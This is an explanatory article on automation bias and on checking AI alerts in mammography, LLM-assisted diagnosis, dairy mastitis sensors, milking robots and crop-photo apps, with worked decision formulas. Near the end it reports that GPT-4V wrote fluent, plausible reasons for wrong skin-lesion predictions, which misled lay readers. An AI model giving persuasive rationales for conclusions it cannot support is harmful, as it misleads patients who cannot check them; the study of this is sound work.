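On the 14 cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so they correctly cleared more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three AI marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the image alone, but only two did with the AI, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

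All the readers worked without AI first, so they may have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. That alone would have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity, even without the AI's influence. The eye tracking is some evidence against this explanation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. Still, ten readers and 14 missed cancers are a small sample for estimating the size of the effect.

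The study also doesn't show that AI makes screening worse overall, because that depends on how many cancers the AI misses and how much it helps with the rest. Let q be the share of cancers that the AI misses and g the gain in the readers' sensitivity for the cancers it marks. If readers lose 32 percentage points on the missed cancers, the AI raises their overall sensitivity only when

g × (1 − q) > 0.32 × q.

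If the AI misses 10% of cancers, g has to exceed about 3.6 percentage points, and if it misses 20%, 8 points. An earlier study of a different tool, with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, found no change in sensitivity or specificity but a 4% higher AUROC, according to Hall (2025).

Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add marks, and median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Reducing misses without adding marks would require a better model.

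A clinic can measure how often its software misses a case by checking a random sample of the people who received no alert. This would not find most of the missed cases, but checking everyone without an alert would be expensive. In the imaginary herd, a farmer would have to examine about 300 unflagged cows to find one sick one. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the mammography study, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of representative cases. She warns that a software update could change the AI's performance without even experienced readers noticing.

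Readers can do even worse when the AI gives them a finished rating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings for mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were always right, which gave readers a reason to trust it.

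### Flawed advice from a language model

Advice from a language model comes with reasoning that a physician can check against the patient's details. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether physicians do so. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources. One group got recommendations without errors, while for the other group the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

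Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores only on the three cases where it contained errors, the unadjusted loss on those cases was about 23 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

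The trial shows that optional advice, trained users and access to other sources together do not provide a reliable check. It does not show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because both groups had AI. Physicians with flawed advice saw three bad recommendations and also did not receive three good ones, so someone who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored below 84.9%. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without removing the problem.

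### Recording one's own judgement first

One possible remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. An early experiment suggested that practice without AI was not enough. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 197 people to classify images of fictitious tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was always wrong about images in which 40% of the cells were dark.

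Some participants classified 40 images alone before the AI was switched on. Their error rate on the misleading kind of image rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI on. Participants who began with the AI misclassified 37% of these images, and still misclassified 33% after it was switched off. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing them did not reliably stop people from following its advice.

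Having worked without AI earlier is different from recording a judgement on the current case before seeing the AI's answer. Pesapane and colleagues tested the second with radiologists, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports. When radiologists saw a wrong AI recommendation from the start, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they read the image first, they gave up a correct first impression for the AI's wrong answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two figures measure slightly different things, since some of the 65 errors might have happened without AI, but they give little reason to think that reading first solves the problem.

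Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, had a larger effect in the same study, cutting both rates by roughly half. About one in five manipulated cases still misled the reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A heatmap can prompt the radiologist to recheck the image for evidence the AI may have misread, though it adds no new evidence about the patient.

Recording a first judgement lets a hospital count how often clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or from wrong to right, after seeing the AI's output. The reasons for a change also matter. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their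 first judgement. A record of only the final rating would not show these changes in confidence.

Making an unaided judgement on every case takes time. If each judgement took as long as a 25-second mammogram reading, this would add almost seven hours of work for every 1,000 women. People who have already made a judgement may also reject good advice. The Danish physicians estimated the risk of infection before they saw the AI's result, and about a third of them then hardly used it.

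### Warning signals from other models

A *behavioural nudge* is a change in how a choice appears that steers people without removing any options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint posted in June, tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those of three language models from different families.

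Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Physicians saw both signals together, so the trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure contributed to the gain or the light alone produced it.

The light is also a weak confirming step because the three models judged the recommendation without new evidence from the patient. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations, and the other models normally miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent of ChatGPT's, 10 of the 100 will get a green light, but at least 50 will if the models have learned from similar texts and share half of its mistakes. Other models may also catch errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than errors that language models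 tend to make, so the signal could work less well in practice.

The physician can check the light in a moment, but each case requires three more model runs. A false green light could also do more harm than no light, since it gives the physician another reason to stop looking.

### Reminding physicians who is responsible

Hospitals often hope that a physician who is responsible for the final decision will check the AI carefully. Liu and Wu tested this idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), a randomised experiment with licensed physicians. Ninety-six passed the attention checks, 24 in each of four groups. They diagnosed 10 written cases and recorded their confidence, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

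The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence*, describes what each group was told about responsibility. One group was told that they alone were responsible for the decision, and another that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. A "dynamic" group saw reminders of their responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, which prompted them to verify the diagnosis before deciding. The control group was told nothing about responsibility.

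| What physicians learned | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| They alone were responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| They and the AI were equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders when they disagreed with the AI | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were solely responsible made almost no difference. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (p = 0.004). Equal responsibility seemed to lower accuracy, though this could be chance (p = 0.07), and it left physicians significantly worse at judging their own accuracy.

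Responsibility itself may not have produced the gain. The reminders also showed physicians when to check again, and a prompt that did not mention responsibility might have worked as well. The groups started with similar accuracy, and those with shared responsibility and those with reminders revised their diagnoses about equally often, so their final scores must differ because of which diagnoses they changed and what they changed them to. With 24 physicians per group, some of the difference could be luck.

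The physicians who saw reminders reported less mental effort than the control group, so the extra checking did not seem burdensome over 10 cases. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might start to ignore the reminders with long use. The experiment also moved straight to the next case whenever the physician and the AI agreed, even if both were wrong. Their agreement does not confirm a diagnosis, because both may make the same mistake when they rely on the same misleading case notes.

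The table shows what each remedy achieved and what it requires of the user. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the effects cannot be ranked.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Extra time | Cases it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Radiologists followed wrong AI in 33.9% of readings, compared with 36.1% when they saw the AI first | One unaided judgement per case | Those in which the user abandons a correct judgement |
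| Heatmap | Roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong AI | Time to study the map | About one in five of those in which the AI was wrong |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher | A glance, plus three model runs | Errors that the other models share |
| Reminder when user and AI disagree | 71.7% correct, compared with 59.2% | A second look at each disagreement | Those in which user and AI make the same mistake |
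| Statement of sole responsibility | No significant effect | Almost none | Potentially as many as with no statement |

These remedies can encourage a physician to use the evidence she already has, but they don't supply new evidence about the patient. They cannot replace a culture or an examination when the existing evidence is ambiguous.

### When waiting does more harm than a false alarm

A check takes time, and a patient who is ill may get worse in the meantime. The check can also wrongly clear her. Whether to check before acting depends on how these harms compare with the harm of acting on a false alert.

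Let p be the PPV and F the harm of acting on a false alert. Let D be the harm that a true case suffers while waiting for the check, m the share of true cases that the check wrongly clears, and M the harm to each of those. If the check rejects every false alert, the average harm per alert is

- acting at once: (1 − p) × F
- checking first: p × (1 − m) × D + p × m × M

Suppose an alert recommends antibiotics, and an unnecessary course does one unit of harm. A bedside examination takes 15 minutes, and a true case suffers half a unit of harm in that time. The examination wrongly clears 5% of true cases, and each of these suffers 20 units of harm. The table also shows a slower test that misses 5% of true cases too, but each case it catches suffers eight units of harm while waiting. All these values are invented.

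| Situation | Harm from acting at once | Harm from checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of alerts right, 15-minute examination | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 12% of alerts right, slower test | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| 50% of alerts right, 15-minute examination | 0.50 | 0.74 |

When the examination is quick and most alerts are false, checking first is clearly better. With the slower test, the delay makes acting at once better. In the last row, the examination is quick again, but half of the alerts are right. Missed true cases now do as much harm (0.50) as the examination prevents by catching false alerts, and the delay adds another 0.24, so acting at once is better. As a model improves, a check that used to protect patients can start to harm them unless the check improves too.

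The Baltimore review took about two minutes. If the reviewers had confirmed a gun at 7:06 and officers had needed the same six minutes to arrive, they would have been there by 7:12. A two-minute delay could get people killed if there is a real gunman, but so could sending armed officers to a teenager with a packet of crisps. A school could lock its doors while staff watch the video, before any armed police are sent, and unlock them if the alert is false.

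Doctors and farmers can both split treatment into a step they take now and a step that waits for a test result. A doctor may have to start antibiotics before a urine culture is ready. A farmer with a severely ill cow shouldn't wait for a milk culture, but he can examine the milk before he treats her. Whoever starts treatment early should also decide who will read the culture result and when. Otherwise the patient may stay on an antibiotic after the laboratory has found a reason to stop it.

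## Disease alerts and photo diagnoses on farms

A dairy farmer can check a mastitis alert in a few minutes by examining the flagged cow's milk. Crop farmers often have no similarly quick way to check a diagnosis, and a phone app may name a disease and suggest a pesticide from a single photograph. Studies on working farms give some idea of how often these alerts and diagnoses are right and how farmers respond.

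### What 102 mastitis alerts turned out to be

smaXtec's bolus tracks a cow's temperature, movement and rumination and estimates how much she drinks. It measures nothing in her milk or udder. The company's software infers mastitis from the bolus readings, but smaXtec doesn't disclose how it weights each reading or what threshold triggers an alert. Pries and colleagues therefore could not explain why the system had flagged any particular healthy cow.

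Researchers followed alerts on nine farms in northern and western Germany from January to November 2025. After each alert, farm staff examined the cow, took milk samples and reported any signs of mastitis. The researchers contacted the farm again after four days, because smaXtec claims that an infection can change a cow's temperature up to four days before anyone can see signs of the infection.

Staff diagnosed clinical mastitis on the day of sampling after 21 of the 102 alerts, and within the next four days after another 19. The PPV was therefore 40/102, or 39.2% (95% confidence interval 30.3% to 48.9%). Pries and colleagues had expected 80% when they planned the study. Eight of the 40 cases were severe, and in five of those eight the alert came before the farmer could diagnose the disease. The number of cases the system missed is unknown because staff did not examine the other cows every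 day.

The PPV ranged from 0% to 100% between farms. Four farms reported similar yearly rates of treated mastitis, from 14.3% to 16%, but had PPVs of 67%, 100%, 6% and 48%, so differences in how common mastitis was probably don't explain the range. Chance must account for some of it, since no farm contributed more than 23 alerts. The farms may also have judged cases differently. Their own staff made the diagnoses and knew about the alerts, which could have made some of them more likely to diagnose mastitis in doubtful cases.

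### Which cows got drugs

Farmers on all nine farms said they verified alerts. Six farms used the California Mastitis Test, two measured the milk's pH, two measured its electrical conductivity and one inspected it by eye, with some farms using more than one method. The treatments show that the farmers did not medicate every cow on the list.

| Treatment | 40 alerts followed by a diagnosis | 62 alerts without one |
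|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory only | 6 (15%) | 32 (51.6%) |
| Antibiotic, with or without an anti-inflammatory | 34 (85%) | 7 (11.3%) |
| None | 0 | 23 (37.1%) |

Seven of the 41 antibiotic courses the farmers gave went to cows without a diagnosis. If they had given antibiotics after every alert, 62 of 102 courses would have. The farmers gave anti-inflammatories, which do not contribute to antibiotic resistance, much more freely.

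The table may still overstate how good the checks were. The questionnaire recorded treatment on the day of sampling, when only 21 cows had a diagnosis. If the published figures cover only that day, at least 13 of the 34 cows in the first column got antibiotics before staff had diagnosed clinical mastitis. Including the seven treated cows that were never diagnosed, about half of the antibiotic courses would have begun without a diagnosis.

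The researchers caution that early treatment may have prevented some cases from appearing. If all seven undiagnosed cows that got antibiotics would otherwise have developed clinical mastitis, the PPV would have been 46%. Even if all 39 undiagnosed cows that got any drug would otherwise have developed it, which is hard to believe, the PPV would have been 77%.

The researchers also give a reason to doubt that treatment hid many cases. If treatment had often stopped mild mastitis from becoming severe, they would have expected few severe cases, but the share of severe cases was higher than in an earlier study in a similar region. This argument is weak, because severe mastitis causes fever and an alert based on temperature should pick out severe cases anyway. A better test would randomly assign flagged cows with normal milk to early treatment or to close observation.

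### Why a farmer might treat before confirming

The claim that alerts come up to four days early makes them hard to refute, because a farmer who believes it can interpret normal milk as a sign that the system caught the infection in time. Hogeveen and colleagues accept that treatment before visible signs may work better, but warn that such early alerts need very high specificity to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. With a PPV of 39%, an alert alone is weak grounds for treatment.

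A farmer may also confirm the wrong condition. The California Mastitis Test detects a raised cell count, which also occurs in subclinical mastitis, where the milk and udder look normal. German guidelines allow treatment of subclinical mastitis during lactation only in special cases, when a fast-spreading microorganism is responsible, and identifying the microorganism requires a laboratory. A farmer could therefore take a positive result as a reason to give an antibiotic when the guidelines don't allow it.

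Farmers also have reasons unrelated to software for giving antibiotics without a confirmed cause. *Dairy farmers’ considerations for antimicrobial treatment of clinical mastitis* (de Jong, van der Velden and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 farmers in western Canada. The farmers relied most on what they could see in the milk and udder, and many used milk yield, cell counts or conductivity to choose which cows to examine. When a cow had watery milk and a hard udder, many called it "*E. coli*" mastitis without a culture. They considered the cow's value and her chance of a cure when deciding whether to use antibiotics, and one said that an udder quarter full of clots would make them treat at once. A German farmer who gave antibiotics without a confirmed cause may have been following similar habits, whatever he thought of the alert.

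### Milking robots and the cows they list

A milking robot makes alerts more important because nobody is there to notice abnormal milk. The robot's sensors check the milk, often by measuring its electrical conductivity, which rises when the udder is inflamed. The software then lists cows with suspicious readings for the farmer.

*Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) compared such lists with examinations of about 7,000 cows on 114 Bavarian farms. Technicians visited each farm once between September 2019 and August 2020 and found clinical mastitis in 3.4% of the cows. According to the study's summary, sensitivity ranged from 31% to 78% and specificity from 79% to 97% for robots from four manufacturers. The table converts these rates into approximate numbers of cows and adds the PPV.

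| Manufacturer and list | Cows with mastitis listed | Healthy cows listed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval, index of 1.4 or more | 43 of 70 | 188 of 1,761 | 19% |
| DeLaval, index of 2.0 or more | 22 of 70 | 49 of 1,761 | 31% |
| GEA, List 1 | 41 of 54 | 325 of 1,562 | 11% |
| GEA, acute warnings | 21 of 54 | 80 of 1,562 | 21% |
| Lely, monitor list | 61 of 78 | 276 of 1,998 | 18% |
| Lely, action list | 22 of 78 | 102 of 1,998 | 18% |
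| Lemmer-Fullwood | 25 of 37 | 118 of 1,508 | 18% |

A shorter list is not always more accurate. Lely's action list includes only cows with a new warning in the past 24 hours, while the monitor list keeps each cow until she has a milking without a warning. A farmer who used only the action list would examine about a third as many cows but miss 56 of the 78 cases, and each cow examined would be no more likely to have mastitis. DeLaval's stricter threshold raised the PPV but halved the number of cases found.

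The smaXtec alerts look more accurate than most of these lists, but the studies counted cases differently. The Bavarian technicians counted only mastitis they could see during their visit. The German study of smaXtec also counted cases that appeared over the next four days, and without them its PPV would have been 20.6%, close to most of the robots' figures. Hogeveen and colleagues found that published studies allowed from 0 to 17 days between an alert and a case, and that systems tended to look better when the period was longer. The Bavarian results are also several years old, so they don't show how well current robots perform.

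With a robot, the list largely determines which cows the farmer examines. Hogeveen and colleagues point out that he has to find each listed cow in the barn and fetch her, which makes a false alert more of a nuisance than in a milking parlour. Bausewein and colleagues expect frequent false alerts to reduce farmers' confidence in the lists. The same cows may also keep appearing on the list, because all four makes of robot were less likely to correctly clear a healthy cow if her last two monthly cell counts had been high. A farmer could easily learn to skip such a cow, although Bausewein and colleagues advise checking her regularly.

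The sickest cows may not appear on the list in time, because the robot can't measure milk from a cow that is too ill to walk to it. Some of the Canadian farmers treated a missed visit as a warning in itself.

Some farms set the milking robot to discard milk automatically when an alert flags possible mastitis. The farmer then loses good milk after every false alarm, even if he later examines the cow and finds her healthy.

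### From a phone photo to a pesticide

Plantix is a phone app that the German company PEAT launched in 2016. A farmer photographs a damaged plant, and a model compares the image with patterns learned from labelled photographs. The app then names a pest, disease or deficiency and suggests what to do. According to GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, the app recognises about 800 symptoms in 60 crops and bases its advice on research from an international crop institute. In India, the app also includes a marketplace, and over 20,000 retailers were using it to supply farmers with chemicals by February 2023, according to FAO's *Plantix Crop Doctor*.

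As with a mastitis alert, the farmer may take the several claims in a photo diagnosis as one answer. The photograph is direct evidence only that the plant looks like others with a certain label. It doesn't establish that the plant has that disease or that the suggested treatment is worth its cost. If the diagnosis is wrong, the treatment will probably be wrong too, and the farmer could buy it before anyone has examined the plant. FAO notes that Plantix takes no commission on pesticide sales and also offers organic remedies.

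India's government launched a public tool, the National Pest Surveillance System (NPSS), in August 2024 with PEAT among its partners. It can identify pests and diseases in 61 crops but gives advice on managing them in only 15, according to Vikaspedia. In *AI-based Pest Identification and Surveillance System for Farmers*, Singh, Malik and colleagues (2024) separate identifying the pest from deciding whether to act. To help decide whether to act, the system uses reports of how severe the problem is in the field. Its developers also want farmers to depend less on pesticide sellers for advice.

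### Laboratory accuracy and field accuracy

Plantix's co-founder Rob Strey told GSMA that the app is more than 90% accurate, compared with 60% to 70% for human experts. The GSMA article doesn't explain how the correct diagnoses were determined. Plantix's own crop scientists label the training photographs, so if experts are wrong as often as Strey says, some labels may be wrong too, and the model could learn those mistakes. Because of this risk, the developers of another app tested the experts who had labelled its images, as *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* describes.

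Independent evidence comes mostly from research models. Many of these studies report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV).

The score is high only if the model finds most cases of a disease and is usually right when it names that disease. Scores are often very high on PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photographs taken under uniform laboratory conditions. They can fall sharply on photographs from real fields, where the light varies and other plants fill the background. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) and *AgriPath* (2026) both measured this drop.

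| Model | F1 on laboratory photos | F1 on field photos |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, trained on laboratory photos | 98.9% | 11.5% |
| *AgriPath*, trained on laboratory photos | above 96% | below 7% |
| *AgriPath*, trained on both kinds | about 97% | about 70–75% |

One cause of wrong diagnoses is that a model can learn features of the photograph unrelated to the disease. *TinyCNN* (2026) used heatmaps to check for this and found that when accuracy fell sharply on field photographs, the most influential parts of the image had shifted from the leaf to the background.

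Training on field photographs helps a great deal, as the last row of the table shows, and photographs from the farm itself may help more. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) tested 14 models on 180 photographs from a commercial orchard. The models' F1 scores fell by 26.5% on average. After full retraining on local images, the best model reached 0.93 out of 1, though it might do less well in another orchard.

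None of these studies tested Plantix, which has learned from farmers' own photographs and may do much better than a model trained only on laboratory images. But the results do show why a farmer can learn very little from an accuracy measured on laboratory images, such as the 98.74% in *GreenAid*. Its developers think the model is unlikely to reach that accuracy in the field unless they adapt it. Even a good field score may not hold where the disease is more or less common than in the test.

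### Causes that look alike

Yellow, curled or stunted leaves can have different causes, which need different responses. In AgWeb's *AI Technology Puts a Plant Doctor in Every Pocket*, an Indian farmer describes asking several people about plants with shrunken leaves. One thought the leaves were a harmless trait of the variety. The farmer then photographed a plant with Plantix, and the app's diagnosis was leaf-crinkle virus, which aphids spread. "Within seconds, I had my answer," the farmer writes. The diagnosis may well have been right, but it was still a prediction. If the shrunken leaves were a trait of the variety, any treatment would have been wasted.

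| Possible cause | What a pesticide could do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | It can't cure the plant, though an insecticide may slow the spread if insects carry the virus | A laboratory test or test strip for that virus |
| Lack of a nutrient | Nothing, because the plant needs the nutrient | Soil or leaf analysis |
| Fungus | A suitable fungicide may limit further damage | Microscopy or a culture |
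| Trait of the variety | Nothing | Comparison with healthy plants of the same variety |

A close-up photograph leaves out some of the most useful evidence. A plant that lacks nitrogen moves it from old leaves to new ones, so the lower leaves turn yellow first. Plants can't easily move iron, so a lack of iron shows in the youngest leaves. A picture of one leaf may not show where on the plant it grew. It also can't show whether the damage is scattered across the field, as damage from an insect-borne virus might be, or follows a strip of poor soil. Plantix includes nutrient deficiencies among its possible answers, but the farmer still has to supply this context.

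Being given the name of a disease can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kosawang found that students who used Plantix felt more confident about their diagnoses, especially when the symptoms were complex. A second cause is also easiest to miss when symptoms are complex.

### Whether farmers follow the advice

Early evidence from NPSS shows that farmers follow pest advice from their phones much more selectively than designers may fear. Kumar, Prusty and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption and Compliance of AI-Enabled Pest Advisories*, surveyed 1,422 people in villages that used the system in Odisha, a state in eastern India. Farmers reported following 418 of the 851 advisories, or 49%. For the brown planthopper, an insect that attacks rice, they followed fewer advisories as the problem became more severe.

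| Severity | Advice | Advisories followed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Drain the field every 10 days | 42 of 88 (48%) |
| Medium | Spray a neem-based insecticide | 33 of 81 (41%) |
| High | Drain the field and spray one of three synthetic insecticides | 25 of 77 (32%) |

The drop was steeper for the yellow stem borer, another rice pest. Farmers followed 17 of 37 advisories at low severity but only one of 10 at high severity. Kumar and colleagues think the main obstacles were the cost and complexity of chemical treatment. This is plausible, but severity and treatment changed together, so the survey can't separate their effects. Rice blast, a fungal disease, was one exception. Farmers followed 12 of 22 advisories to use fungicide but only two of six to flood the field.

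A farmer who ignores an advisory may be right to do so. The researchers did not check whether each advisory was correct or how much crop the farmer lost, so the 49% does not measure under-reliance. Some farmers who drained a field as advised might have drained it anyway. The villages were also early adopters. *AI Pest Control to be Widened* (Roy, 2025) reports that NPSS had only about 30,000 users in July 2025, although the government planned to offer it to some 146 million farmers.

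The agricultural organisation CABI surveyed nearly 1,000 chilli farmers in southern India about three of its own digital advice tools, one of which includes AI for identifying pests. Its PlantwisePlus Blog reports that users adopted 11% more pest-management practices than other farmers and used less synthetic pesticide. Farmers who already wanted to spray less may have been more likely to use the tools. Results were also better among users who had help from an adviser, so the tools may not account for all of the difference.

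An adviser can also confirm a diagnosis. In Ghana, the Pezego app lets a farmer assign a pest report to an agricultural extension officer, who checks it. The questionnaire in *Pezego-HITL* (2026) sensibly asks farmers separately how much they trust the pest names and the recommendations. It also asks whether an officer's check makes them trust the advice more. It should do so only if the officer looks at more than the same photograph, for example by visiting the field. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali advice system, warns that farmers who can't easily reach an officer may immediately act on a wrong chemical recommendation.

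### From a forecast to a decision to spray

Even a correct diagnosis isn't enough reason to spray, because the disease may be too mild to justify the expense. A *disease-risk forecast* is a weaker reason still, because it only estimates whether conditions favour a disease, usually from the weather and the crop's stage of growth. Warm, wet weather might put a whole district at risk of a fungus that has not reached a particular field. According to GSMA, Plantix's makers hope to predict outbreaks weeks ahead, which could help farmers decide when to start checking their crops.

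*Field scouting* means walking through a field and recording how many plants have the problem and how badly. It corrects a bias in phone diagnosis, since a worried farmer will probably photograph the worst leaf. A scout who examines plants at regular intervals can tell the farmer how much of the crop is affected. Wadhwani AI's *Early pest alerts for crop protection* describes models within NPSS that both identify and count cotton bollworms. The count is more useful than the identification for deciding whether to spray.

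An *action threshold* is the amount of disease or the number of pests at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Let C be the cost of spraying, L the eventual loss from each unit of disease found, and k the share of that loss that the spray prevents. Spraying pays if the amount found is greater than

C / (L × k).

As an invented example, suppose a wheat farmer in India can spray a one-hectare field against leaf rust, a fungal disease, for ₹2,500. Each 1% of leaf area with rust will eventually cost him ₹500 in lost grain, and the spray prevents 80% of that loss. The threshold for spraying is 2,500 / (500 × 0.8), or about 6% of leaf area. The farmer might spray below 6% because rust can spread while he arranges the treatment. Scouts' ratings also vary, so a result near the threshold would justify checking the field again.

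The photo model can't supply k, which has to come from field trials of the fungicide. *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* reports both kinds of evidence, gathered separately. Researchers trained a model to recognise a maize disease and tested fungicides in field experiments that did not use the model's output.

Suppose an app diagnoses leaf rust from a photo and is right 90% of the time. In one of every three fields with rust, the disease covers 30% of the leaf area and will cost the farmer ₹15,000 if left untreated. The other two have too little rust to matter. The chance that the diagnosed field has a serious outbreak is 0.90 × 1/3, or 30%. Hiring a scout costs about ₹1,000, based on the range of ₹800 to ₹1,200 that *AI driven multi modal deep learning system for wheat disease detection* gives for a field survey in India.

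If p is the chance of a serious outbreak, the expected costs in rupees are

- doing nothing: 15,000 × p
- spraying at once: 2,500 + 3,000 × p
- scouting, then spraying only if the outbreak is serious: 1,000 + 5,500 × p

The 3,000 is the 20% of the loss that the spray does not prevent, and the 5,500 is that amount plus the cost of the spray. The calculation assumes that the scout always judges the field correctly and that the delay does no harm.

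| Chance of a serious outbreak | Do nothing | Spray at once | Scout first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ₹750 | ₹2,650 | ₹1,275 |
| 30% | ₹4,500 | ₹3,400 | ₹2,650 |
| 80% | ₹12,000 | ₹4,900 | ₹5,400 |

When the chance of a serious outbreak is 30%, scouting is cheapest, even though the app's diagnosis is 90% likely to be right. Scouting is the best choice whenever that chance is between about 11% and 60%. If the farmer can scout the field himself and values his time at ₹200, the range widens to 2% to 92%.

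This calculation leaves out several factors. A delay of several days would be a reason to spray at once, especially with fungicides that protect healthy leaves but do little for infected ones. Harm to people and wildlife, and the risk that the fungus becomes resistant, would be reasons not to. An app could help farmers weigh these factors by having them enter how many plants are affected before it displays a pesticide. If the farmer has photographed only one leaf, it could recommend checking more of the field.

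## Wording a likely diagnosis in a chat assistant's answer

A photo-diagnosis app chooses from a fixed list of plant problems, while a chat assistant such as ChatGPT uses a large language model to write a new answer to whatever the user types. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which one in three people used AI for physical or mental health advice.

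A hospital can test the wording of a sepsis alert before any nurse sees it, but nobody can check a chat answer in advance, because its wording depends on the question. Chat answers usually give reasons in fluent prose and often move from cause to treatment within a few lines, so the reader gets a prediction and a recommendation as one piece of advice. A nurse can examine the patient and ask a colleague, while someone at home asking about a mole may have no other adviser. But unlike an alert, the assistant can ask for missing evidence or explain how to get it.

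### Written reasons and people who can't check them

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's use of an AI diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs of skin as showing either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image model had classified the same photographs, and the researchers chose them so that it was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed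 their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations came out best overall because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of predictions that are right, a written explanation does better than a bare prediction when

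13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p) > 8.6 × p − 14.6 × (1 − p),

which holds when p is above about 58%. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI. It also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

GPT-4V received the image model's predicted diagnosis and wrote reasons for it, even when the prediction was wrong. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely included invented signs but often relied on unclear ones. In one case the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. A reader who compared this explanation with the photograph might well have thought it fitted. To reject it, she would have needed to know that harmless moles can be irregular too.

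The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the reasons and how much from the tone.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 17.7 points for physicians who saw written explanations and 25.8 points for those who saw only the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy.

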